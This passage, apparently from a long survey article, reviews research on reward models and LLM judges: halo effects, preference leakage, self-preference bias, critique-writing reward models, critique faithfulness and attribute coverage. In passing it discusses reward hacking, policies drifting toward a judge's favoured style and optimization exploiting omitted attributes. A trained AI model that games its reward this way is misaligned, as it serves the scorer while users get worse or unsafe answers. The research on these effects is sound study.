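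Trained people show the same effect. Sunkavalli compared models and human markers on the same traits, using two sets of English-language essays. On the first set, the median correlation was 0.19 for the models and 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human markers. On the second, it was 0.37 for the models and 0.53 and 0.59 for the human markers. An earlier comparison, which used different essays for models and people, had suggested that models were at least as prone to halo effects as people. Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved.

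Scoring each competency in a separate call reduced the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16 in a test of six cheaper models. This supports the one-prompt-per-attribute design of compositional preference models, though it requires more calls. When Feuer and colleagues also scored criteria separately, the scores changed a great deal, but the ranking of the compared models stayed the same.

### How different models read the same principle

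If attribute names had a fixed meaning, changing the scorer would make little difference. Clifford and colleagues tested this by taking ten principles from each of six models and having all six models apply every principle to pairs of responses. Each model decided whether a principle applied and, if so, which response the principle favoured. They tested both the original algorithm's principles and the refined ones from ICAI+.

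| Agreement on | Different models, original principles | Different models, refined principles | Same model, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the principle applies | 82.8% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Which response it favours | 72.2% | 73.0% | 80.5% |

(The paper's introduction gives 73.0% for the original principles, apparently by mistake.)

Two models guessing at random would agree on the favoured response half the time, so 72% agreement is far from perfect. Much of the disagreement comes from inconsistency within each model, since repeat runs differed on about a fifth of the votes even at the setting meant to remove randomness. The prompt may have contributed, because it instructed the models to be decisive and to withhold a vote only when a rule could not apply, which turns near ties into votes.

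The weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano, also lowers the average. With the original principles, it agreed with each of the others on only 65% to 67% of votes. DeepSeek v3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o agreed with one another on 78% to 80%, close to the overall figure for repeat runs. These figures each come from only three datasets and have wide margins of error, but they suggest that better models may interpret principles more similarly than the average implies. Agreement between models would still not show that they interpret a principle as people do.

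Rewriting the principles barely changed agreement on the favoured response, so clearer wording does not seem to be enough to raise agreement. The type of criterion matters more. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found relatively high agreement on criteria with an explicit signal in the text, such as whether a response refuses a request.

Models can also share an understanding of a criterion but apply it more or less strictly. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models mark answers as right or wrong. Switching models changed leniency by up to 56 percentage points, while design choices rarely affected accuracy. Even updating a model can change how strictly it scores. In Sunkavalli's study, which used a scale of 0 to 1,000, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 133 points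 lower than Sonnet 4.5 did. Standardizing the scores, as Go and colleagues do, removes a uniform difference in strictness, but only if the developer recalculates the averages for the new scorer.

A developer needs evidence from outside the scorer to break the scoring circle. For factuality, this could be a reference answer or people's ratings of the same responses, and for word counts or formatting it could be a program. Without such a check, the objection defeats the claim that the score measures what its name describes, but the score can still be used to predict preferences, even if it is badly named.

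### Why a list of principles is not yet a decision rule

Even if everyone agrees on which response each principle favours, the list of principles may not determine a winner. In the earlier example about sleeping better, "gives specific steps" would favour the long plan, while "is concise" and "is easy to read" would favour the short answer. The short answer would win a majority vote. If the principle with the best record on past pairs decided, the long plan might win. A language model that reads all three principles could choose either.

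Clifford and colleagues measured such differences on three datasets with six models, using lists of 30 principles. A language model that read the list chose the same response as a majority vote in 73.4% of new pairs, and in 78.4% with refined principles. Both figures have a margin of error of about four points. Agreement between the language model and the priority rule rose from 71.0% to 75.2%.

They also fitted decision trees, which check one principle at a time and branch on the result. With the original principles, the trees predicted only 58.0% of people's choices on new pairs, compared with 60.7% for the majority vote. There is a mathematical reason why small trees might struggle. To reproduce a majority vote over an odd number d of principles, a tree needs at least

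2^((d−1)/2)

end points, or 16,384 for 29 principles. The tree cannot settle on response A until it has found (d+1)/2 votes for A, because the remaining votes could otherwise reverse the result. Each end point therefore covers only a small share of the possible votes. A priority rule needs just 2d + 1 end points, or 59 for 29 principles. A small tree will tend to learn a priority order even if a vote would describe people's choices better.

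Clifford and colleagues conclude that a list of principles is not yet a decision rule, because it does not settle what to do when the principles conflict or when none of them quite fits. When a language model fills these gaps with its own preferences, some of the accuracy comes from the model and not from the list. They therefore want others to report which models proposed, applied and combined the principles, and to evaluate the list and the combiner together. They also suggest using the disagreements to find vague principles that people should revise.

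The argument applies most directly to unweighted lists. A compositional preference model combines its attribute scores using a formula with fitted weights, so that step requires no interpretation. The scores themselves still depend on how the scorer interprets each attribute.

### Judges related to the models they evaluate

A reward can look good only because the model judging the results has similar preferences. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* warns that such an evaluation stops being meaningful once systems learn to imitate the judge.

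*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied a case in which this happens without any intention to imitate. Preference leakage occurs when a judge gives a model inflated scores because that model learned from data written by the judge or a related model. The team had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 answer 30,000 prompts and trained small "student" models on the answers. The same three models then judged the students against one another.

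The leakage score measures how much better a student does with the related judge. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The score is the average of this excess over the two students being compared. These are the results for GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral-7B students, averaged over two benchmarks:

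| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series | 2.8% |

The effect isn't universal, since the score for GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero. Where it occurred, much of it came from surface features. In a later test, rewriting the responses to neutralize their style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could hardly recognise their own students' writing when asked, so instructing a judge not to favour related models may not help much. A correction calibrated on held-out data worked better and reduced one measure of the bias from 17.8 to 7.3.

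Those students learned from whole answers, but a reward model supplies only judgments. In a more comparable experiment by the same team, GPT-4o and Gemini chose between pairs of responses, and the students learned from those choices through direct preference optimization. The leakage score was 5.2%, which suggests that students pick up less of a model's preferences from its judgments than from its writing.

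These results support Go and colleagues' decision to use Claude 2 to judge responses selected with GPT-3.5's scores. Using a judge from another company should remove most of the advantage that comes from scoring and judging with related models. But the evaluation will still miss errors that both models make, such as rating a detailed wrong answer as good.

A panel of judges has the same limitation. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family. A panel with several judges from the same family therefore provides fewer independent opinions than it has judges.

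### Self-preference when judges use rubrics

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether judges favour their own outputs when applying yes-or-no criteria. They used criteria that a program could check, so they knew the right verdicts. For outputs that failed a criterion, they divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

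On a programming benchmark, most of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1. GPT-5's ratio was about 20, which implies that it wrongly passed at most 5% of the failures by unrelated models, so even a moderate error rate on its own code would produce a large ratio. When the researchers compared outputs that were about equally hard to judge, GPT-5's ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in three groups and to zero in the easiest group. On a test of precise instructions, nearly all the ratios were slightly above 1, but the difference was clear for only two.

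On HealthBench, whose criteria often require judgment, GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of over four points out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11. Llama models showed no strong self-preference. The researchers had no correct verdicts here, so they used a majority vote of five language models as the reference. These numbers therefore measure departures from other models' verdicts, not necessarily from the truth.

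A panel of judges reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Pombal and colleagues also found slightly more self-preference when judges marked one criterion at a time than when they marked the whole rubric together, so marking criteria separately to reduce halo effects may make self-preference a little worse. Judges showed much more self-preference when they compared two responses directly than when they used either form of rubric marking.

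Two other studies from 2026 differ on whether models still favor their own answers when they grade with a rubric. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models judging medical answers ranked their own 1.22 places higher with a five-criterion rubric and 1.26 higher without one. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no self-preference in a test with a rubric. 5.6 Luna gave its own answers an average of 0.874 and those of Anthropic's Sonnet 5 0.886, while Sonnet 5 gave Luna's answers 0.861 and its own 0.864. This test of only two models shows that the bias can be absent but not that rubrics remove it.

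All these tests vary the source of the response but not the source of the criteria, so they don't show whether a judge also favours rubrics from related models, or applies those rubrics in a way that other models would not. The agreement experiment by Clifford and colleagues is suited to studying the second possibility, since every model applied principles from every other, but its published averages pool the principles from all six models.

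In best-of-n selection and GRPO, self-preference matters only if some of the policy's responses have more of the favoured style than others. The reward then pushes the policy towards that style. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking but did not test this.

Developers can avoid circular evaluation by asking people which responses they prefer or by using tasks with checkable results. Without either, a high win rate from a related language model judge is weak evidence that people would like the responses. That win rate is not enough to support a claim on its own, though the reward may still be good.

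### Anchoring the scores to human choices

Much of this criticism can be answered well when the weights come from human choices, as they do in compositional preference models. If GPT-3.5's factuality score partly measures detail, the regression gives it whatever weight best predicts what raters chose. A useless score gets a weight near zero, and a score that tends to be higher for the responses raters rejected can get a negative weight. The developer can then test the result on new human choices. On this view, people can use the model's factuality score even if they would define factuality differently.

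The reply is weaker for systems that make little use of human choices, such as rubrics with assigned weights or the reward of Gaebler and colleagues, which takes its weights from language models' rankings. Even in the compositional model, "helpfulness" alone performed nearly as well as the full list of attributes, so most of the performance came from the scorer's own concept of helpfulness.

Agreement with human labels is also an imperfect check. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that rules that ignore the quality being judged could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. The principles that Clifford and colleagues extracted matched human labels no more than 67% of the time on average. The datasets may differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but this level of accuracy does not necessarily mean that a system has identified what raters care about.

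A more basic limit is that fitting can change the weights of the supplied concepts but cannot add a missing one. Two responses with the same 14 scores get the same reward whatever the weights are. If two answers to a medical question have identical scores but 90% of raters prefer the one that admits the evidence is uncertain, the model will still predict that 50% prefer it, and more preference data will not change that.

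Scoring errors set the same kind of limit. If a scorer gives the da Sica answer and a correct answer the same mark for factuality, no weight on that mark can separate them. Raising the weight increases the reward for every other false answer that the scorer marks as factual, and lowering it to zero removes factuality from the reward. A developer who finds such a case needs a better scorer or an outside source of facts. If raters turn out to care about an unlisted quality, the developer has to add it to the list before fitting the weights again.

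## Attribute scores and written critiques as explanations

A developer can fix a scoring error or a missing attribute only after noticing it, so it matters how well a reward model's output explains its scores. The explanation can take the form of attribute scores or a critique, in which the model describes in prose what is good or bad about a response.

A good explanation of a reward should give the reasons that actually produced the score, let a person predict how the score would change if the response changed, and let them correct any mistakes they spot. An explanation can sound convincing without doing any of this. For example, "The answer is clear and thorough" fits almost any high-scoring response, but clarity may not have affected the score, and the comment doesn't help a person predict the score of an answer half as long.

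### What a weighted sum explains

When the weights are fixed, a reward can be broken down exactly into the contribution of each attribute. In the Java example, factuality supplied nearly half of the lead on the five printed attributes, a share that comes directly from the model's calculation of the reward. A person can also work out how much one more point for factuality would add to the reward, and can change factuality's weight.

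The compositional model doesn't record why a response got a particular attribute score. For example, it gives no reason for the 5 out of 10 for factuality that GPT-3.5 gave the answer crediting the Mona Lisa to da Sica. Someone who wants to know what reward the answer would get without the false name has to guess the new factuality score before using the formula. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* found that judges often give the same response different ratings, so even a perfect account of the scorer's reasons would not make that guess reliable. A developer who disagrees with the 5 can overwrite it, but the scorer may make the same mistake on the next response.

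### Reward models that write before they score

An ordinary reward model has to judge a response in one pass through the network. *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) introduces CLoud, a reward model that first writes a critique c of a response y to a prompt x. A small output layer then computes the reward r(x, y, c) from all three.

CLoud first learns to imitate critiques by a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B. It then writes its own critiques of the training responses, and the output layer learns to predict preferences from those critiques. The output layer therefore trains on the same kind of text it will receive when the model is used.

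CLoud's average accuracy on RewardBench was 4.65 percentage points higher than that of ordinary reward models at eight billion parameters and 5.84 points higher at 70 billion. In best-of-16 selection, its win rate was only 1.84 points higher at the smaller size and 0.89 points higher at the larger. Llama 3.1 405B supplied the preference labels and judged which responses won, so the RewardBench results are the better evidence.

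*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, DeepSeek's generalist reward model, which writes its scores as text instead of using a separate output layer. The model writes principles suited to the prompt, critiques the responses in light of them, and gives each response a score from 1 to 10. In reinforcement learning, it receives a reward of 1 if the best response gets the highest score and −1 otherwise. Because its principles and critiques vary from run to run, it can judge the same responses many times and add up the scores.

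DeepSeek-GRM, with 27 billion parameters, averaged 69.9 over four benchmark scores. Without the principles, it averaged 67.5. Summing the scores from 32 runs raised the average to 71.0, and using a second model to discard the less reliable half of the runs raised it to 72.8. The much smaller ArmoRM averaged 69.2.

Principles do not always improve accuracy. GPT-4o chose correctly in 76.1% of RewardBench's Chat Hard pairs without principles and in 75.9% with principles it generated itself. Keeping only the principles that had led to the right answer raised accuracy to 77.8%, but developers can do that only when they already know the right answer.

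In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model that first classifies the question by type. For mathematics and programming, it solves the problem itself and compares the responses with its solution. For ordinary conversation, it writes a rubric with weights, justifies the weights, quotes the responses and picks a winner. The reward in reinforcement learning depends only on the verdict, and is 1 if the verdict is right and −1 if it is wrong. The table gives accuracy in percent.

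| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, 8B | 90.4 | 67.7 | 64.6 | 74.2 |
| INF-ORM, 70B (single score) | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 | 78.8 |
| RM-R1, 7B, from Qwen | 85.2 | 70.2 | 66.4 | 73.9 |
| RM-R1, 32B, from a DeepSeek reasoning model | 90.9 | 83.9 | 69.8 | 81.5 |

The large RM-R1 leads because of its scores on RM-Bench, where it reached 91.8% in mathematics and 74.1% in code, compared with previous bests of 73% and 63%. Solving a problem before judging the answers evidently helps. The table is weaker evidence that the written rubrics help, and the small RM-R1 does no better on average than ArmoRM.

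RM-R1 writes numerical weights, but no formula uses them. The model reads its own rubric and writes A or B, so its verdict can differ from the one the weights imply, just as different combiners can pick different winners from the same principles. There is also reason to doubt the written reasoning, because some versions of RM-R1 first learned to imitate arguments for a known conclusion. Chen and colleagues gave o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet pairs of responses with the preferred one marked and asked for reasoning that justified the choice. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the versions built on ordinary Qwen models, but not those built on reasoning models, to imitate that reasoning. DeepSeek-GRM's training included some similar examples, and Liu and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes took shortcuts in its critiques when it already had the answer.

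### Whether the score follows from the critique

A critique explains a score only if it helped produce that score. CLoud's output layer has access to the response as well as the critique, so it could ignore the critique. The same is possible in DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1, which still have access to the responses when they generate the verdict. Researchers have tested whether critiques affect scores by swapping or removing the critiques, and by editing the judge's input.

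A reward model's accuracy can depend on which model wrote its critiques. When Ankner and colleagues trained CLoud's output layer on critiques by the 405B model instead of CLoud's own, accuracy fell at both model sizes, which suggests that the layer uses the text. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) found a larger effect. Reward models based on a small LLaMA model got 54.5% of RewardBench's reasoning pairs right without critiques, 75.0% with critiques by GPT-4 Turbo and 43.1% with critiques by the much weaker LLaMA2-7B-Chat.

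Even if critiques affect overall accuracy, an individual reward may not depend on its critique. Liu and colleagues built their own version of CLoud and combined the rewards from eight critiques per response. Its average rose only from 68.5 to 68.8, while DeepSeek-GRM's rose from 67.9 to 70.6 with the same number of runs. They attribute CLoud's small gain to its reward varying little even when the critique changed a lot. The output layer may have relied mostly on the response, or the critiques may have differed in wording but given similar judgments of quality.

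*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges were less consistent when prompted to give a verdict without an explanation. Writing an explanation therefore improves consistency, but perhaps only because it gives the model more computation before it decides, regardless of the explanation's content.

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared critiques written before the verdict with critiques written after it. Language models write from left to right, so a critique that comes after the verdict cannot have influenced it. Two models, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, judged responses to medical and science questions, and GPT-OSS-120B checked whether each critique supported its verdict. In seven of eight settings, critiques written after the verdict supported it more often than those written before. The fact that a critique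 supports a verdict is therefore no evidence that it produced the verdict. This argument applies strictly only to Qwen2.5-3B, because GPT-OSS-20B normally reasons before answering. Putting the verdict first also gave the best trained policy in 12 of 16 comparisons, though many of the margins were within the variation between runs.

*RealMath-Eval* (2026), which compares how language models and experts mark mathematics, describes two cases of the opposite mismatch, in which the judge named the student's key error but still gave too many marks.

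Another approach is to edit the response and check whether the critique changes to match. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, changed an important point in one response from each of about 1,000 pairs. Llama 3.1 8B updated its assessment of that point in 64.5% of cases, and in 34.0% it repeated a claim that the edit had made false. After they trained the model to prefer well-supported justifications, the figures were 88.9% and 11.1%. The trained model's critiques depend more on what the response contains than before, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this does not establish that the critiques reflect how the model reaches its decisions.

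In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had judges compare two summaries, one by a language model and one by older software, with true labels, false labels, uninformative badges or no labels. The texts stayed the same, but the judges' rankings and explanations shifted substantially with the labels. An explanation that praises a summary's accuracy is not faithful if a different label would have changed the verdict.

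*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) reports a related experiment in law. Language models had to name the statute or precedent behind a verdict, and they named the right one in at least two thirds of cases. Replacing that authority with an unrelated one changed the verdict in 0% to 21.7% of cases on CaseHOLD, a test about the rulings in US court cases, and in 30% to 76.7% of cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court. Some verdicts may rightly have stayed the same because the facts could settle them, but the citation alone was poor evidence of what the verdict depended on.

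The design of such tests can affect their results. *CRoS* (2026) examined a common test that cuts a model's reasoning short and checks whether the answer changes. When the researchers inserted one sentence that gave away the answer into otherwise identical reasoning, the faithfulness score ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 depending on where they put it.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

With only two responses to choose from, a judge that guesses is right half the time. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore compared judges' reasons with those of expert raters. They split each rater's written explanation into separate points and asked 19 language models for five reasons each. Another model matched these reasons to the rater's points. Each reason could match at most one point, so a vague remark could not count several times.

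In one example, a user wants advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The human expert preferred response B, noting that A leaves out the product's name, uses hashtags and breaks the limit, and that B omits the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 also chose B and gave three of these four points. The smaller o3-mini chose B too but gave none of them. It cited B's emojis and the heading "Under 100 Characters" as strengths without checking the length of the advertisements.

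The best models recovered only about 40% of the experts' points. Some of the other reasons the models gave may have been valid ones that the expert left out, so the remaining 60% is not an error rate. The comparison between models is more informative. Although o3-mini's verdicts were about as accurate as o3's, it recovered little more than half as many of the experts' points.

Training on verdicts alone made the model's reasons worse. The share of points humans made that also appeared in the model's reasons fell from 25.1% to 21.1%, and the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%. When the researchers multiplied the reward for the right verdict by a score for matching the experts' reasons, one-sided praise almost disappeared, and the share of human points matched rose to 37.2%. On creative writing with different annotators, however,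 that share rose only from 23.9% to 25.3%, so part of the improvement may be specific to the raters whose reasons the model learned from.

Better reasons also came with better verdicts. The larger model scored 82.0% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, compared with 75.7% when trained on verdicts alone. When rewarded only for its reasons, the model produced verdicts that contradicted its own text.

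Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a second team at Alibaba, measured how often a correct verdict came with a flawed critique in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. The rate was 44.2% for a seven-billion-parameter RM-R1 and 26.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one example, a judge picks the better of two answers about the French Revolution because of its structure and calls both factually correct. The human critic objects to inaccuracies in the worse answer.

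Gemini 2.5 Pro decided which critiques were flawed by comparing them with human ones. On 49 hand-labelled critiques, it was right 91.8% of the time when it compared the main points, but only 73.5% of the time when it had no human critique for comparison. The sample is small, but the lower accuracy is a reason for caution about studies in which a language model checks explanations unaided, as in the experiment on the order of verdict and critique.

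Human critiques are expensive, so the team trained a second model to predict how well a critique would match them and used it on data that had only verdicts. *EnGRICH* (2026), a newer method that also uses human critiques, measures the match with

F1 = 2M / (a + h),

where M is the total strength of the matches, a is the number of claims in the model's critique and h is the number of human points. If a critique makes five claims and three of them fully match the four human points, F1 is 6/9, or 0.67. Adding five irrelevant claims lowers it to 6/14, or 0.43, so padding does not pay.

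### People's explanations of their own choices

The reasons people give for their judgments are an imperfect standard too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that people often cannot report what caused their judgments. In one study, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had any effect.

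In another of their experiments, students watched an interview with a teacher who was either warm or cold. Those who saw the cold version found his appearance and accent irritating, and tended to think that these traits had lowered their opinion of him. But the traits were the same in both versions, so their opinion of him had changed how they rated the traits. This is a halo effect, and a scorer with the same tendency could produce equally misleading attribute scores.

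Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their choices by citing causes that seem plausible, and are right when those causes are also the real ones. A reward model that reproduces raters' reasons may therefore reproduce plausible causes instead of real ones. The same doubt applies when Movva and colleagues compare their features with raters' explanations.

Such reasons can still justify a verdict. The advertisement in response A exceeds 100 characters whether or not its length caused the expert's choice, so a judge that checks the length has a sound basis for its verdict. Comparing a critique with human reasons tests whether it justifies the verdict, and swapping and editing test whether its stated reasons caused the verdict.

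### A medical answer with one wrong dose

Suppose a doctor asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. The response is fluent, detailed and correct, except that it recommends 1,500 mEq instead of about 150.

A fixed list of attributes handles this badly. If the scorer misses the extra zero, the right and wrong versions get the same reward. If it catches the error and lowers only the factuality score, from 10 to 1, the correct version's chance of winning rises only to 62% with the weights that Go and colleagues fitted to GPT-3.5's scores. A wrong answer that was one standard deviation better on helpfulness and detail would get the same reward as the correct version. The developer could see that factuality was low but not which statement was false, and raising the weight on factuality would affect every other prompt.

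The published rubric for this question has a criterion for the dose, but a wrong answer that fails only that criterion still gets 81%. The rubric is a much better explanation because it identifies the fault, and anyone can predict that correcting the dose would bring full marks. It is also easy to adjust. A developer could push the wrong answer below 50% by raising the criterion's weight from 1 to more than 4.3, or by giving zero to any response that fails it. But the rubric would not penalize the response for also recommending a dangerous dose of a second drug that the rubric's writer had not expected.

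A model that writes a critique could catch both errors, provided it knows the medicine. It might write that 1,500 mEq is ten times the recommended amount and dangerous, which a doctor could check in seconds. But nothing determines how far the score should fall, and the model might still give 7 out of 10 because everything else is excellent. The doctor could not predict the score from the critique, and has no weight to change.

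Some reward models also show where a response is wrong. The reward model in *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) marks each sentence for whether it agrees with a source text and whether it is correct. If the source gave the wrong dose, a sentence repeating it would count as faithful but incorrect. *Text2Grad* (2025) trains a reward model to write a critique and label passages of the response as good or bad. Training can then penalise only the words that state the wrong dose.

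### Written reasons for each criterion

In the standard format that Zhang and colleagues tested, the judge explains whether the response meets each criterion and answers true or false, and the reward is a weighted sum of the answers. These answers fully determine the reward, and a person can check the explanation for each one. For example, if the judge passes a response with the wrong dose and explains that "the response recommends sodium bicarbonate", a developer can see that the judge ignored the amount and can reword the criterion.

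This format needs a separate call to the judge for each criterion, and marking the whole rubric in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. Ratings from 0 to 10 matched their critiques less well than true-or-false answers did in seven of eight settings. But the ratings produced better policies in 10 of 16 comparisons, probably because they separate responses that would otherwise tie.

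The judge's written reason may also have had no effect on its verdict. Tapwal and colleagues address this by having the judge first write a note for each criterion, citing passages from the source. The judge can't change the notes afterward and scores each criterion from them alone. A weighted sum of the scores then ranks the summaries. In their tests, changing the labels affected this procedure much less than it affected ordinary judging. A person could correct a false note and have the judge score again. The safeguard is complete only if the judge can't see the original texts while scoring, since it could otherwise score from them directly.

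Sun and colleagues check whether a critique's reasons are enough to support its verdict. Their system, DeCert, splits the critique into claims, tests each against the responses, and works out which response the verified claims support on each criterion. For general questions, correctness and following instructions have weights of 0.30 each, completeness 0.25 and clarity 0.15. Suppose the verified claims show that response A is more correct and response B is clearer, but don't cover the other two criteria. A leads by 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15, but the missing criteria could shift the balance by up to 0.55, so a verdict for A does not yet follow. If the critique also establishes that A follows the instructions better, A leads by 0.45, and the verdict follows because A would still lead by 0.20 even if B were more complete.

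DeCert also has a language model list the important issues before it is given the critique, and lowers the score of a critique that misses them. A Qwen model trained this way scored 76.2% on RM-Bench, compared with 73.5% for the same model trained on verdicts alone. However, DeCert uses these checks to choose training examples, so the finished judge can still write a verdict that its reasons don't support.

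A rubric with written reasons still has no criterion for the second drug. A developer could add a catch-all criterion for other serious errors, with space to describe them, but would have to decide in advance how many points to deduct for an error nobody has thought of.

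## Whether the attributes cover what raters value

Coverage is the extent to which the whole list of attributes captures what raters value. The missing criterion for a second drug is a failure of coverage. Nobody has a complete inventory of human values to check a list against, but developers can look for signs that something is missing.

### Three tests of coverage

A developer can compare a reward model built from the attributes with an unrestricted one, which learns from the same choices but can use anything in the text. If the unrestricted model predicts new choices much better, the attributes miss something that affects choices. Predictions based on the named features found by Movva and colleagues achieved 67% of an unrestricted model's gain over guessing.

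Comparing an attribute-based reward model with an unrestricted one can help show whether the attributes miss something raters value, but the result depends on how good the unrestricted model is. In Go and colleagues' 2023 experiments, a conventional reward model selected worse responses than a model built from 14 attributes, probably because the conventional model had too little data. That result doesn't mean the 14 attributes covered everything raters value. Vague attributes such as "is helpful" can also close the gap between the two models, so the comparison is worth running both with and without them.

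Another test is to ask raters for their reasons and count how many match an attribute on the list. Movva and colleagues' features matched 60.4% of raters' explanations, though some of the rest may have been too brief or careless to match. A recurring unmatched reason is a good candidate for a new attribute.

The developer can then add the candidate attribute, refit the weights and check whether predictions improve on pairs that weren't used to find it. This can take a lot of data. Suppose that adding "admits uncertainty" changes the model's prediction on 5% of new pairs, and the new prediction is right for 60% of those. Accuracy rises by one percentage point, and the developer needs about 2,000 new pairs for that gain to be twice its standard error.

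Average accuracy is also a poor guide to the importance of attributes that rarely decide a comparison. If warnings about drug interactions decide one comparison in 200, adding an attribute for them can raise accuracy by at most half a percentage point, even if all of those comparisons involve a serious danger. A developer who keeps only the attributes that noticeably improve prediction would drop this one.

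### The ceiling on prediction

When raters disagree, no model can predict all of their choices. Suppose 90% of raters would make the same choice on half the pairs in a dataset, and 60% would on the other half. A model does best by always picking the majority's choice, which matches a randomly chosen rater on 75% of pairs, so an accuracy of 73% would be close to the maximum.

In general, if a share p of raters prefers the first response, the ceiling is the average over all pairs of the larger of p and 1 − p. In this example, two randomly chosen raters would agree on only 67% of pairs, which is below the ceiling because either can disagree with the majority. A good model can therefore match a rater more often than another rater does. Estimating the ceiling requires several independent choices per pair, but many preference datasets have only one. A model that is given the rater's identity can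 exceed this ceiling by learning that person's tastes.

Reaching the ceiling shows that the attributes account for the predictable choices between the responses in that dataset, but it is little evidence that they would do so for other responses. If all the responses in the dataset are polite, leaving politeness off the list does not lower accuracy. A policy trained on the resulting reward could then become rude without penalty, and the original test could not have revealed this risk.

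Ghazaryan and Dönmez found a similar problem with reward-model benchmarks. Across 24 models, RewardBench scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with accuracy on labelled tests of safety, morality and ethics. Their correlation with avoiding stereotypes was 0.56 for race and 0.52 for religion, but −0.37 for gender. A high benchmark score therefore gave developers no reason to expect a model to avoid gender stereotypes.

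### Choices, stated values and benefit

"What raters value" can mean what they choose, what they say matters to them, or what would serve them. Suppose someone asks whether two medicines are safe together and prefers a confident "yes" to a hedged answer that mentions a risk, but also says that safety comes first. If the medicines do interact, the choice went against both the person's stated value and their interests. Researchers can test whether attributes cover what raters choose by predicting their choices, and what raters say matters by collecting their reasons, but neither test establishes what would have served the person.

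In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers rate the overall quality of responses from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A second group marked whether each response had any of ten kinds of error, such as refusing a reasonable request, repeating itself or stating something false. The 900 responses were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, from four language models and the original human-written sources.

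The researchers then used a regression to predict the quality ratings from the errors. Six of the ten error types contributed to the prediction. Refusals lowered ratings the most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had much smaller weights. The other four types, which included harmful content, had no weight and were also the rarest, each found in fewer than 1% of responses. People surely object to harmful responses when they see them, so this is again a problem of missing variation.

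The weight on factual errors may be low because the people rating quality didn't notice them. It may also be low because the people marking errors missed so many that their marks were a poor measure of accuracy.

A second experiment suggests that raters often missed errors. The researchers instructed the models to write either authoritatively or with caution and uncertainty, without telling the raters. They then checked a sample of 300 responses themselves. The table gives the share of responses, excluding refusals, that had a factual error.

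| Style | Crowdworkers' count | Researchers' count |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' percentages fit counts of 6 out of 48 for cautious responses, 12 out of 59 for ordinary ones and 14 out of 57 for assertive ones. This is weak evidence that assertive responses contained more errors than ordinary ones, but there is much stronger evidence that the crowdworkers' and researchers' judgments differed. Cautious responses had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

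Assertiveness also correlated with rated quality (0.68). A reward model built from attributes and fitted to such ratings could therefore predict them well by rewarding a confident tone. Adding factual accuracy as an attribute would improve the predictions only slightly, even though a user who acts on the answer needs it to be true.

Asking people about an attribute can change how they judge. The group that looked for errors also gave overall ratings, and these correlated more strongly with nearly every error type than the ratings of people who had not seen the list. A checklist may therefore bring raters' choices closer to what they say they value. For the same reason, a developer who wants to test whether the attributes cover what raters value should collect reasons from raters who haven't seen them.

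### What optimization does to an omitted attribute

An omitted attribute may do little harm while a reward model only predicts choices. Optimization can make the omission much more costly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove this in a model with the following assumptions:

- People value several attributes, and more of any one of them is always better.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, so at the limit, raising one means lowering another.
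- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The reward rises with each attribute it includes, but it leaves out at least one that people value.
- The optimizer keeps going until the reward is as high as it can be.

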